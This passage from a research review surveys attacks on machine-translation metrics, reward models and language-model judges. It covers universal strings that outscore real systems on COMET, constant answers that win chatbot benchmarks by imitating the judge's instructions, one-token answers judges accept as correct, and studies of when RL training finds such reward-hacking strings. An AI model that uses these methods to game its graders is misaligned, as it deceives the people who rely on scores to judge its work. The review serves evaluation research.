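The string scores almost eight points higher than a working translation system in Japanese and about two points higher in German. Its chrF of 2.7 means it shares almost no text with the Japanese references.

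Part of the string's advantage comes from its consistent scores. M2M100's scores for single Japanese sentences run from 14.7 to 99.7, with a standard deviation of 15.4, because it translates some sentences well and others very badly. The string's scores run from 42.5 to 91.7, with a standard deviation of 6.9. A fixed string that always gets a fairly good score can beat a real system on average even though the system's best translations score higher, and a table of averages doesn't show this difference.

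The string tuned on the 2023 pairs also outscored M2M100 on the 2024 pairs. Its score fell from 83.1 to 79.1, but M2M100's fell further, from 78.6 to 71.4, so the 2024 pairs were probably harder.

The local search took about an hour and three quarters on eight professional graphics processors, making 140 token replacements at 44 seconds each. Each replacement required scoring 250,000 candidate strings against 2,074 sentence pairs, which is about 520 million scores, or some 73 billion over the whole search. This was feasible only because the small output layer was the only part of the metric that had to run for every score. The large encoder processed each candidate string once, for about 35 million strings in all, and the embeddings of the sources and references could be reused throughout.

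The method finds a good string but does not guarantee that it is the best one. The local search changes one token at a time, so it stops when no single replacement improves the string, even if changing two tokens together would. The remaining gap to the embedding's 91.1 could mean that better strings exist, or that no string has an embedding close to the ideal one. Deguchi and colleagues describe the exact problem as NP-hard, a term for problems with no known efficient solution. Their argument shows only that checking every string is infeasible, which is weaker than NP-hardness but still justifies using an approximation.

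### A place on the leaderboard

The English-to-Japanese string got a COMET score of 83.1 on the WMT 2023 test set, higher than at least six of the 16 real systems with published scores. These included two versions of the translation model NLLB, as well as ANVITA (82.7), KYB (80.8) and AIRC (80.7). The best system scored 88.2. Deguchi and colleagues had tuned the string on the same test sentences and their references, which no entrant could have done during the competition. But an entrant could have tuned a string on an earlier year's data, and the result on the 2024 test set suggests that it would have scored about as well. In 2024, COMET scores also helped determine which systems human raters would see.

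The string also partly works for language pairs it was not made for. Deguchi and colleagues scored the same English-to-Japanese string on three other WMT 2023 test sets. It got 63.4 from Japanese to English (M2M100 got 69.1), 62.1 from English to German (66.0) and 60.7 from German to English (75.6), so it no longer beats a real system.

The string still scores higher than a wrong translation should. The unrelated Ukrainian sentences that Zouhar and colleagues tested on COMET averaged 47.2. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar test of XCOMET-XXL, a larger related model, on 6,902 examples. When a reference for a different sentence replaced the right one, the average score fell from 88 to 45, although the source and the translation still matched. COMET models therefore normally give much lower scores when there is a mismatch, and a string that scores above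 60 in three foreign language pairs avoids part of that reduction.

The hub text was tested on only one metric and against a weak translation system. Deguchi and colleagues compared it with the smallest version of M2M100, which they chose as a widely cited baseline. M2M100 was about five years old when the paper appeared at the conference. The strongest 2023 systems scored four or five points higher than the hub text, even on the data used to tune it. The hub text would probably pass for a mediocre system, which is still a problem for the metric because the text translates nothing.

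Deguchi and colleagues say that the method would carry over to other metrics, but they tried only the 2022 COMET. That seems doubtful for some metrics. MetricX processes its inputs together, so it has no separate embedding of the translation to optimise or invert, and the local search would have to run the whole large model for each of the 73 billion scores. A search that uses only the scores, like Mu and Lim's, would be a more natural choice for such a metric.

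### Filtering the strings out

A person who glanced at the output would notice five writing systems in one sentence, and a program could catch it by checking the language. Mu and Lim concede that their strings are easy to detect and suggest looking for long runs of symbols. They also tried two automatic checks on 100 examples. Their joined string did worst on a grammar-correction program, with 2.64 against 1.59 to 2.17 for the summarizers. The other check, which parsed each output and its reference and compared the grammatical relations, would not have caught the string, because its score of 0.168 fell in the middle of the summarizers' range (0.131 to 0.202).

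Deguchi and colleagues answer that the filter seems obvious only after someone has shown the need for it, and that people already use raw COMET scores to rank systems and select training data without checking each text. This is a good answer in practice, because no one looks at the output when a program filters millions of sentence pairs by score.

They also argue that their hub decoding produces fluent sentences, which would be much harder to detect than the final string. The scores do not support this very well. The fluent Japanese sentence gets 61.3, ten points below M2M100, and the German one gets 46.6, about what unrelated sentences get. The local search that raised the scores also made the strings unreadable. It is still unknown whether a fluent sentence can do as well against COMET, although the hotel review shows that one can against BLEURT.

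Mu and Lim's reply points to that possibility. They expect the two sides to keep adapting. Once a scoring program accepts only grammatical text, they expect the attacker to look for fluent text with false content, which people will have to read to see what is wrong. Filtering out ungrammatical text is easy, but it doesn't change the metric itself.

Deguchi and colleagues recommend using a second metric, and chrF would have exposed their string immediately. Mu and Lim are more sceptical of adding metrics, with some justification. They built one string to fool three metrics at the same time, although they had to know in advance which three.

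### Constant answers that please a judge

The text that a language-model judge rates is part of the judge's input, which allows a different way to write one answer that scores well for every question. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested three popular chatbot benchmarks that use a version of GPT-4 as the judge. They entered a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the user asks.

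Constant answers that praised themselves or asked for a high rating won less than 1% of comparisons. The successful answer instead imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so that the judge would misidentify the texts it was comparing. An automatic search then improved the opening of this answer by trying random changes and keeping those that raised the judge's preference for it. Zheng and colleagues assumed that the benchmark's questions were secret, so they ran the search on public questions from other sources.

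| Benchmark | Measure | Constant answer | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Win rate, adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | Score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The search helped most against open models. With Meta's Llama 3 as the judge, the handwritten answer won 2.9% of comparisons with the 8-billion-parameter version and 0.4% with the 70-billion-parameter version. After the search, it won about 95% with both. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was easier to fool with a handwritten answer because it follows instructions better.

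The judge misidentifies what it is supposed to rate, whereas COMET embeds the hub text and scores its quality wrongly. Separating the judge's instructions more strictly from the text it evaluates might prevent the judge's failure but would not prevent COMET's.

Other constant answers need no such trick. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found some by accident while training a model on reasoning problems. The language model Qwen2.5-72B compared each answer with the correct one and replied yes or no. The model being trained learned to write only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", fewer than 30 tokens long, and the judge kept accepting it.

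They then tried ten fixed answers on five question sets, two on general reasoning and three on mathematics. The answers were a blank space, three punctuation marks, two opening phrases such as "Thought process:", and the word "Solution" in four languages. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted these answers as correct, on average and for the worst combination of answer and question set.

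| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to check answers, looks respectable when its results are averaged over several strings, but it accepted "Thought process:" for 87% of the problems from a mathematics competition. An average can therefore hide a single string that works, which is all a search needs to find.

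A fixed list also understates what a search would find. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of such judges, cites work in which tokens found by searching a judge's own output distribution raised the rate of wrong acceptances above 90% for 22 of 24 judge-dataset combinations. The survey treats this as an upper bound because more realistic tokens had much less effect.

### Whether training would find the same strings

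Newer judges vary widely in how easily fixed strings fool them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried 14 fixed strings on seven judges with 471 mathematics problems. xVerify, a small judge built for checking answers, accepted each string on at most 0.4% of the problems. Qwen3.6-35B, a general model from 2026, accepted essentially only one of the 14. R1-Distill-Verifier accepted a lone "{" on 63% of the problems, while the model it was built from accepted the same symbol on 13%.

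Lyu and colleagues also asked when a string that fools the judge will spread during training. To predict this, they multiply two rates. If the model produces a string at rate p and the judge wrongly accepts it at rate a, then N answers per training step contain on average

$$N \cdot p \cdot a$$

rewarded copies, which they call the string's exposure.

They trained a small Qwen model with GRPO, using 256 answers per step and the judge as the only reward. On its own, the model almost never wrote any of these strings. Only 19 of its 174,760 answers fell into one of the 14 families, and no string took over within 300 steps. They therefore added the strings to the model's earlier training data, at rates from 0.3% to 4%. A string then took over in 12 of their main runs, each time the one with the highest exposure, measured in rewarded answers per step. The string that the judge accepted most often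 took over in only six of the 12. No string with an exposure below about 1.9 took over in those runs.

With an acceptance rate of 100%, a string would therefore have needed to make up about 0.75% of the answers at the start. An English-to-Japanese system would not write a mixture of Czech, Burmese and Thai that often, so the hub text is unlikely ever to appear in training with COMET as the reward. The hotel review did appear, because the training data contained hotel reviews. The calculation assumes that a model's initial rate of writing a string stays roughly the same until rewards accumulate, and Lyu and colleagues tested only one small model on mathematics. Even so, the calculation explains why token-by-token search finds texts that training never reaches.

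### Scoring every possible one-word answer

If the text is only one token long, a search can try every token. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten open reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. Reward models learn from human preferences to score a chatbot's replies, and developers use those scores as the reward when training the chatbot. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma and about 128,000 for those built on Llama.

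Because the search is exhaustive, the winner is certain to be the highest-scoring one-token answer. The winner was usually sensible. A small Gemma-based model put "LOVE" first, and a Llama-based model from the same developer put "freedom" first. Some high scorers were odder. The Gemma-based model gave "sonder", an obscure word from 2012 for the realisation that every stranger has a life as vivid as one's own, nearly the same score as "Love".

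To look for answers that score well regardless of the question, Christian and colleagues also asked for the best and the worst thing ever. Most tokens scored poorly on both questions, but a few scored highly on both, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible". A person might accept "depends" as a reply to either question, so this is a milder failure than giving a hotel review a high score as a translation. A more general fault was that common words scored higher than rare ones in at least seven of the ten models on each question. Common words also tend to be more positive, and after they allowed for that, the effect remained in five models for the "greatest" question, two for "best" and eight for "worst".

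An exhaustive search takes too much computation even for two or three tokens, so the search for answers longer than one token used Greedy Coordinate Gradient. This algorithm uses the gradient to estimate which token replacements would raise the score, then scores the resulting strings. Because it only tries real tokens, it avoids the problem of embeddings that match no token. On the small Gemma-based model, the best single token scored 4.56, while a three-token answer consisting of the word "LIFE", a full stop and a pair of asterisks scored 9.45.

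The search's one-word winner was an answer most people would accept, but longer winners were ungrammatical, with emoji and fragments of praise. When the question was about the worst thing ever, one search began with a row of x's and ended with a string containing claims that the matter is never measurable and much debated, followed by "This famous response WINS!" Answers that stressed how subjective the question is scored well for both best and worst.

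The highest-scoring words depend partly on which pretrained model the reward model was built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, repeated the exhaustive search with 54 versions of the question. For questions about good things, Llama-based models ranked words about personal achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical preference data and changed only the base model. They traced it to the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assign to these words before any reward training.

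## Rewriting a given output until metric and judge disagree

A search can also start from an ordinary output, such as a machine translation or a reply in a conversation, and edit it until a metric's score is clearly wrong. The edited texts look much more like the ones people evaluate than a string of mixed Czech and Thai does. They are also harder to check, because it takes judgment to decide whether two changed words made a translation slightly worse or much worse.

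### An edit can change the right score

Most editing searches come from research on text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories such as positive and negative film reviews. A researcher swaps a few words of a positive review for near-synonyms. If the classifier then labels the review negative, it has made a mistake, provided the edited review is still positive.

Quality scores are less stable than sentiment labels under small edits. *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of changing "movie" to "dish" in the reply "That's my favorite movie". The sentiment stays positive, but the reply no longer makes sense in a conversation about a film. A metric should therefore lower its score, even though a sentiment classifier should not change its answer.

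Attacks on text classifiers usually use an embedding model to check that the edited text still means the same. Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, explain why this check does not help with translation metrics. Such a metric itself roughly measures similarity in meaning, so if the embedding model rates two texts as equivalent and the metric does not, either could be wrong. Deciding which one is wrong takes an outside judgment, and human raters are too slow to consult at every step of a search.

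### Edits that cost too many points

Huang and Baldwin ran their search without human judgments and collected them afterwards. They scored about 19,000 German-to-English translations by systems from the 2012, 2017 and 2022 WMT competitions with BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET. For each translation, they looked for an edit, with as few changes as possible, that lowered a metric's score by more than one standard deviation of that metric's scores. The edited text also had to be fairly natural English according to the language model GPT-2. They did not require the meaning to stay the same, because they expected a small edit to lower human ratings less than it lowered the metric's score.

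They used four existing search programs. CLARE hides part of the sentence, has a language model fill the gap, and keeps the change that lowers the score most. A genetic algorithm swaps words for others with similar embeddings. Input Reduction deletes words one by one, and DeepWordBug changes individual letters. The table shows how often each program found a suitable edit for the 2022 translations.

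| Search program | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE (fills gaps) | 99.4% | 99.6% | 20.7% |
| Genetic algorithm (swaps words) | 70.8% | 75.1% | 11.8% |
| Input Reduction (deletes words) | 43.8% | 34.2% | 52.8% |
| DeepWordBug (alters letters) | 9.1% | 6.5% | 9.6% |

COMET was much more robust than the other two metrics when words were changed, but its score often fell sharply when words were removed. These figures alone don't show any errors, since a translation that is missing a word may deserve a much lower score.

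Ten fluent English speakers then rated how much of the reference's meaning each version expressed. They saw the original and edited translations side by side, with the changed words highlighted. Huang and Baldwin chose this layout because they expected it to make raters exaggerate the damage, which would make excessive penalties harder to demonstrate. At least three people rated each of 2,800 pairs.

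In 25 of the 36 combinations of metric, year and search program, the metric's score fell significantly more than the human rating did. The search therefore also finds underrated outputs, which a metric scores much lower than people would. A developer who uses the metric to filter training data or rerank samples will throw good translations away.

The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. The search kept only edits that lowered the metric by a full standard deviation, so it selected for the metric's errors. Huang and Baldwin also standardised the metrics on ordinary system outputs, but each rater's scores on everything that person had rated, including the damaged texts. If those texts widened the spread of the human ratings, each human penalty looks smaller than it was.

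The edits hurt the best translations most. On the 2022 data, CLARE and the genetic algorithm cut the correlation with human ratings by more than 0.2 for BLEURT and more than 0.4 for COMET. Huang and Baldwin think this is because both metrics were trained on earlier years' ratings, which contain few very good translations with one small change. Sentence length explains little, since the 500 translations on which people and metrics disagreed most were only slightly shorter than average, at 19.5 words against 21.9.

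Edits made without a search change metric scores less, because a search selects the worst edit it can find rather than a typical one. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, a 2025 study of Indian languages, found that paraphrases and synonyms hardly changed COMET's scores. That fits the table, in which swapping similar words caused a large drop for only about one translation in eight.

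### An inconsistency within BERTScore

Huang and Baldwin also found a test that needs no human ratings. BERTScore can compare any two texts, so it can compare the edited translation with the original as well as with the reference. Write o for the original, p for the edited version, r for the reference and s for the standardised score. They searched for edits that satisfied both of these conditions:

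$$s(o,o)-s(p,o) < 0.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad s(o,r)-s(p,r) > 0.4$$

The first condition means that the edited version is almost the same as the original, and the second means that it is clearly worse than the original when compared with the reference. Both conditions could not hold if BERTScore behaved like distance on a map, because moving a point by less than 0.3 cannot take it more than 0.4 further from any other point.

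CLARE found such edits for about 4% of some 4,000 translations, the genetic algorithm and Input Reduction for about 1% or less, and DeepWordBug for none. A similar search on BLEURT found none in 1,000 translations. BLEURT treats the reference and the output differently and gave much lower scores when the damaged text served as the reference, so few edits could meet the first condition.

Cosines alone can produce this inconsistency. Suppose the embeddings of the original and the reference are 20° apart, and an edit moves the original's embedding 10° further from the reference. The similarity to the original falls by 0.015, from 1 to 0.985, but the similarity to the reference falls by 0.074, from 0.940 to 0.866. The same edit lowers the cosine about five times as much when the starting angle is 20° instead of 0°. BERTScore averages many such cosines, so some of its inconsistency probably comes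 from the formula and not from the underlying language model.

### Using a strong model in place of human judgment

Chen and colleagues put a judgment of quality inside the search. In their method, AdvEval, one language model writes candidates and a strong model, the gold judge, stands in for human raters. The metric under test is the victim. AdvEval sees only the victim's scores, not its internals. For each starting text it proceeds as follows:

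1. The writer receives the task, for example a conversation that needs a reply, with up to ten of the best earlier attempts and their feedback scores in ascending order.
2. It writes new candidates intended to score higher.
3. The gold judge rates each candidate from 0 to 100. It does so eight times, and the average is the gold score.
4. The victim scores the same candidate, also on a scale from 0 to 100.
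5. The program combines the two into a feedback score and returns to step 1, until the feedback score passes a threshold or the budget of 300 queries runs out.

When the aim is an overrated text, the feedback score is

$$S_{\text{feedback}} = S_{\text{victim}} - \alpha\, S_{\text{gold}}$$

and for an underrated text the signs are reversed. A larger α makes the writer pay more attention to the gold judge. Chen and colleagues set it to 1 throughout. An overrated text counted as a success if the gold judge gave it less than 30 and the victim scored it more than 40 points higher. An underrated text needed a gold score above 70 and a victim's score more than 40 points lower.

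They tested 12 metrics on 11 datasets of dialogue replies, summaries and questions written to match a given answer, taking 100 samples from each. The metrics ranged from BLEU and ROUGE through BLEURT and BERTScore to judges built on open language models. They also ran several fixed rules and two older attacks, BERT-Attack and TextFooler, which replace words one at a time. The table gives average success rates on DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations.

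| Method | Underrated texts | Overrated texts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with a synonym | 3.8% | – |
| Expand phrases | 6.0% | – |
| Jumble the words | – | 30.9% |
| Negate the previous speaker's line | – | 43.6% |
| TextFooler | 33.9% | 46.9% |
| BERT-Attack | 41.7% | 57.0% |
| AdvEval | 92.2% | 93.7% |

The last column leaves out BLEU, BLEURT and BERTScore because Chen and colleagues did not search for texts that reference-based metrics overrate. They reasoned that any change to the text would lower the score. The universal strings for BERTScore and the hotel review for BLEURT show that this is too optimistic, so AdvEval's results don't measure overrating by these metrics. For underrated texts, BLEU raises AdvEval's average success rate. AdvEval succeeded against BLEU on every sample, because a good reply that shares no words with the reference scores close to zero.

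In one conversation, a waiter recommends a steamed fish and the customer asks, "Is it good?" AdvEval's reply that the metric underrated was "You'll never eat better." TextFooler started from "Sure, it's a most popular dish" and changed "dish" to "flat", which ruined a reply that was supposed to stay good. Human annotators marked 65% of TextFooler's supposedly good texts as bad. AdvEval's reply that the metric overrated was "I have never had it", which is fluent and on topic but odd from someone who has just recommended the fish.

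BLEURT looks far more robust here than in Huang and Baldwin's results. BERT-Attack succeeded on 1% of the DailyDialog samples, whereas CLARE, which also replaces words, lowered BLEURT's score for nearly every translation. The tasks differ, but Huang and Baldwin's criterion for success was also easier to meet. They used a gap of one standard deviation, much smaller than the 40 points out of 100 used here, and their search did not require the edited text to remain good.

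AdvEval was less successful where few texts could meet its conditions. A summary has to be judged on whether it agrees with the article, and AdvEval's average success rate for overrated summaries was only 58.8%. A good question has to be answerable from the article and match the given answer. Against the judge built on the 7-billion-parameter Baichuan model, AdvEval found underrated questions for only 11% to 25% of the samples, and TextFooler did better on three of the four question datasets and tied on the fourth. Overrated texts were generally easier to find than underrated ones. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because there are many more ways to write a bad reply than a good one.

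### How far to trust the gold judge

Chen and colleagues repeated the search without the gold judge, using only the victim metric's score as feedback. Against UniEval, a trained metric for dialogue and summaries, the success rate on DailyDialog fell from 96% to 6% for overrated replies and from 95% to 34% for underrated ones. The search stopped too early because candidates quickly reached the target score. A capable writer that aims for a high score will often write a good reply, so the search needs the gold judge to steer it towards bad ones.

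But the search also exploits the second opinion's mistakes. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that each score is the text's true quality plus an error. With α = 1 the quality cancels:

$$S_{\text{victim}} - S_{\text{gold}} = E_{\text{victim}} - E_{\text{gold}}$$

A text gets the same feedback whether the victim metric overrates it or the gold judge underrates it by the same amount. If the two errors are independent and the gold judge's are half as large, a fifth of the score gap in an average successful rewrite comes from the gold judge's errors.

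Another problem is that Chen and colleagues used the same model as writer and judge, Google's PaLM 2 in most experiments and GPT-4 for underrated summaries and questions. Earlier evidence suggests that a GPT-4 judge is lenient with GPT-4's own translations. Such leniency would inflate the count of underrated texts, since the model has to rate its own text as good. It should do less harm to the overrated half, where the model has to rate its own text as bad.

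Nine PhD students checked the labels on 780 texts, 260 from each of AdvEval, TextFooler and BERT-Attack. Three of them marked each text as good or bad, and the majority vote was taken as the human label. Chen and colleagues report that the gold judge agreed with this label more than 80% of the time on average, but that average includes the older attacks, whose damage is easier to recognise. On AdvEval's texts, agreement was 75% for dialogue, 78.3% for summaries and 72% for questions.

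These figures are close to the agreement among the students themselves, which was 77%, 77% and 68%, so the task may not allow much higher figures. But if about a quarter of AdvEval's labels are wrong, its 93.7% success rate on dialogue drops to roughly 70%, which is still a high failure rate for the metrics.

Other evidence suggests that language models are less reliable judges of this sort of text than of ordinary answers. In *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025), pairs of automatic evaluators agreed on about 70% of normal answers and about 60% of adversarial ones. However, agreement stayed high on answers to questions with shuffled words.

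Chen and colleagues used a stricter gold judge, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 together, when the victim was InstructGPT, a commercial OpenAI model. On 50 DailyDialog samples, the search succeeded for 84% of overrated replies but only 24% of underrated ones. They interpret the 24% as a sign that InstructGPT is more robust. The stricter judge may partly explain the low rate, because both models must approve of a reply before it counts as good.

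### A few words that raise any answer's score

AdvEval starts a new search for every text. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, instead looked for one short phrase that raises a language-model judge's score when added to the end of any answer. Unlike the constant answers that fooled chatbot benchmarks, the phrase leaves the original answer in place.

They assumed that the attacker cannot experiment on the real judge, so they learned the phrase on a substitute, or surrogate, called FlanT5-xl, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The learning data came from SummEval, which has 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each, and TopicalChat, which has 60 conversations with six replies each. Two summaries from each of 20 articles, or two replies from each of 12 conversations, were enough.

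The search builds the phrase one word at a time. It appends each word of an English word list to all the training texts, scores them with the surrogate, and keeps the word that gives the highest average score. It then repeats this to add a second word, and so on up to four. The resulting phrases are ungrammatical runs of rare superlatives and words for the quality being rated. Raina and colleagues also tried to improve the phrases with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the algorithm that found emoji-laden answers for reward models, but this made no difference or made them worse.

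They tested each phrase on new articles, adding it to one summary at a time and leaving the other 15 unchanged. With 16 summaries, the average rank without the phrase is 8.5, and a phrase that always ranked its summary first would bring it to 1. The judge either scored each summary from 1 to 5 or compared summaries two at a time, in which case the altered summary's score was the average probability that the judge preferred it. These are the results on FlanT5-xl itself.

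| What the judge rated | Method | Score without phrase | Score with four words | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | Single scores | 3.73 | 4.74 | 1.03 |
| Consistency with the article | Single scores | 3.88 | 4.35 | 1.71 |
| Overall quality | Pairs | 50.0% | 51.3% | 7.96 |
| Consistency with the article | Pairs | 50.0% | 57.1% | 6.32 |

A search found four meaningless words that, when added to almost any summary, put it in first place for overall quality if the judge scored each summary separately. The same search achieved very little when the judge compared summaries in pairs.

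The phrases transferred well to other judges for dialogue, especially when the judge rated continuity, but often failed for summaries. The overall-quality phrase raised Llama 2's average summary score from 3.74 to 4.44, but lowered GPT-3.5's from 3.76 to 3.52 and Mistral's from 1.92 to 1.83. GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to shorter phrases, perhaps because the longer ones fit the surrogate too closely. These results are more mixed than Raina and colleagues' summary of their paper, which says that Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and ChatGPT return the maximum score whatever the text.

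Raina and colleagues also tried to detect the phrases by flagging unnatural text. On a test set where half the texts contained a phrase, the best F1 scores ranged from about 0.70 to 0.82. Flagging every text would score 0.67, so the detector was hardly useful for some of the summary phrases.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, retested both this phrase search and AdvEval among 15 attacks on judges of machine translation. The learned phrases transferred poorly to all four judges. Searches that use the judge's scores to rewrite a whole answer, a family that includes AdvEval, did better. The most effective attack, however, was a fixed template that combined several known tricks for misleading a language model about its instructions, and it involved no search.

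### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

Raina and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison as a defence, although it takes far more computation. To rank 16 summaries, a judge that scores each one separately makes 16 judgements, while a judge that compares every pair in both orders makes 240.

They first suspected that comparison was protected because the judge sees each pair of texts in both orders. To win both times, a phrase must make the judge more likely to answer "A" when its text comes first and less likely when it comes second. They tested this by learning phrases for one fixed position, but these worked only slightly better, if at all, so some other feature of comparison must provide most of the protection. A phrase that pushes a single score towards the top of the scale may have no such effect when the judge also sees a rival text.

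Later work agrees only in part. The strongest attack that Li and colleagues tried succeeded 94.6% of the time against single scores and 51.1% of the time against pairs. The gap exaggerates the benefit of using pairs, because the two rates measure different things. Any unexplained rise in a single score counted as a success, while the 51.1% is a serious failure rate, since it counts how often the judge failed to choose a good reference over a deliberately bad answer.

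Pairwise comparison has its own weakness. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) added irrelevant features, such as a more assertive tone, to the worse of two answers. Pairwise verdicts changed much more often than single scores did, and judges seldom declared a tie even when the answers were equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's scores for two sets of answers differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10, yet when it had to choose between them, it still picked winners, often a different one on a repeated run. Adding a phrase to a clearly worse text is unlikely to make a pairwise judge prefer it, but a small change can decide the result between two nearly equal texts.

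### Newer judges

Stronger judge models can still be fooled. Li and colleagues found that seven attacks raised the scores GPT-5 gave in 83% of cases, though by an average of only about 1.2 points out of 10. The attacks raised scores more often, and by more on average, when the judge was the open reasoning model gpt-oss-120B. Neither reasoning ability nor special training as a judge gave consistent protection. The wording of the judge's instructions strongly affected the results. One attack succeeded against the same small model 37.5% of the time with one widely used prompt and 96% with another.

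Their figures subtract the change in a separate estimate of quality, because an attack may really improve an answer. For translations and summaries, that estimate comes from BLEURT. It correlated well with human ratings (0.868) on 200 outputs, but those outputs were hand-picked, and BLEURT is the metric that the hotel review fooled. A text that fools both BLEURT and the judge would look like a real improvement.

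Padding an answer does not always raise its score. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a language-model system that scores people's exam answers. Repeating the answer lowered the score slightly, and restating the question's scenario made answers 77% longer without changing the average score.

A search can try many such changes and keep those that work. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, started from good answers to chatbot questions and changed only the style, using eight types of edit based on known biases of judges, such as a preference for longer answers. At each of 25 steps, a program picked the edit that seemed most likely to raise the score, while still trying less familiar ones. A helper model rewrote the answer, and the program used the judge's new score to measure how well the edit had worked. Scores from five judges, including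 Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, rose by 1.3 to 2.0 points on a 9-point scale.

A rewritten answer may get a higher rating because it is better. Yang and colleagues used a language model to check that most answers kept over 90% of their meaning, but they did not ask people whether the quality had changed. In a test on machine-written research papers, their search raised DeepSeek-R1's average rating from 5.67 to 7.63. Repeatedly asking a model to improve the text, with no attempt to exploit biases, raised it to 6.84, which is about 60% of the gain, and some of that increase may reflect better papers.

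Most of the edited answers that had fooled one judge failed to fool another. The judges' biases sometimes conflicted. Special characters raised scores from Gemini and Qwen3 but lowered them from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. All five judges gave higher scores to longer answers and to italics.

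## Why the overrated outputs score well

Experiments support three causes of overrated outputs: the ratings a metric was trained on, the way COMET turns embeddings into a score, and the use of samples as references in MBR decoding. The explanations for wrong years, the hotel review, BERTScore's full stop and the doubled translation are still untested hypotheses, though fairly small experiments could settle most of them.

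### Ratings of ordinary translations

If a regression metric can infer nothing about an input's rating, it minimizes its average squared error by predicting the average rating. Zouhar and colleagues found that WMT's DA ratings average between 0.51 and 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the languages. A metric that falls back towards such an average will give a moderate score to a text unlike its training data, even if the text deserves zero.

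The researchers scored three kinds of worthless output with the 2022 versions of COMET and CometKiwi. The random sentences in the table are good human translations of other texts, with their words shuffled in the last row.

| Output | COMET, English to German | COMET, German to English | CometKiwi, English to German | CometKiwi, German to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real system | 0.837 | 0.855 | 0.800 | 0.794 |
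| Empty | 0.335 | 0.353 | 0.315 | 0.537 |
| Random sentences | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.447 |
| Random sentences, words shuffled | 0.244 | 0.264 | 0.232 | 0.307 |

Shuffling lowered the scores by 0.07 to 0.14, even though the sentences were unrelated to the source. Part of the score therefore reflects fluency, regardless of the source.

Other experiments by the same group show that the training ratings cause some of the error. When the group removed the worst-rated quarter of the English-to-Chinese translations from COMET's training data, the average score of an unchanged English-to-Chinese test set rose from 0.770 to 0.789. Removing the best-rated quarter lowered the average to 0.751. The group also retrained COMET with the year of each rating campaign in front of the training translations. Ratings had averaged 0.721 in 2019 and 0.749 in 2021, and the retrained metric gave the same test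 translations 0.737 with the tag "2019" and 0.749 with the tag "2021". These effects are far too small to explain why a blank line scores 0.5, but they show that COMET's scores depend partly on things unrelated to the translation.

Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *MetricX-24*, directly tested how a lack of bad training examples affects the metric. After training on MQM ratings alone, it scored a real translation above an empty string only 51% of the time, which is about chance. Adding a small number of artificial bad translations to the training data raised this to 94%. They ran each version only once, but a difference this large is unlikely to be random.

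A gap in the training data does not always lead to overrating, however. The version trained without artificial examples still ranked strings of random words below real translations 99.9% of the time, probably because the pretrained language model could already detect them. An empty string has no words from which the model could detect a problem.

The artificial examples did not fully solve the problem either. Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2024), in *MSLC24*, gave the finished MetricX-24 empty German translations of real English texts and got middling to high scores. An empty string can score below the real translation in every comparison and still get a middling score, so both results can be true. Their test was small, with ten items each of sentences, phrases, single words and punctuation marks.

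### Where the hotel review came from

The training-data explanation may also apply to BLEURT's hotel review, but the evidence is weaker. Yan and colleagues found reviews in their English–German training corpus, which explains how the translation model came to write one but not why BLEURT scores it highly.

They do not explain why BLEURT scores it highly, because BLEURT is a separate model with its own training data. Yan and colleagues suggest that this data, which comes from translation corpora and includes many artificially altered sentences, has a similar imbalance, but they did not test the idea.

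Their results suggest that the output language matters more than the reviews. The German-to-English model had also learned from hotel reviews, since they used the same corpus in both directions, yet training it against BLEURT did no harm. The English-to-Chinese model learned from a different corpus and did collapse. Two experiments would help. If a translation model trained without the reviews found some other universal text, the corpus would determine only which universal text a model finds. If BLEURT, retrained without reviews, gave the German review a low score, the cause would be BLEURT's own training data.

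### Numbers and names that look alike

Amrhein and Sennrich suggest that COMET tolerates wrong years because of XLM-R, the pretrained model inside it. XLM-R may give very similar embeddings to different numbers and to different rare words such as names, and later training on ratings may not undo this. Wrong numbers are also probably rare in the outputs that people rate for WMT, but the lack of examples doesn't seem to fully explain the weakness, because retraining on artificial errors did not remove it.

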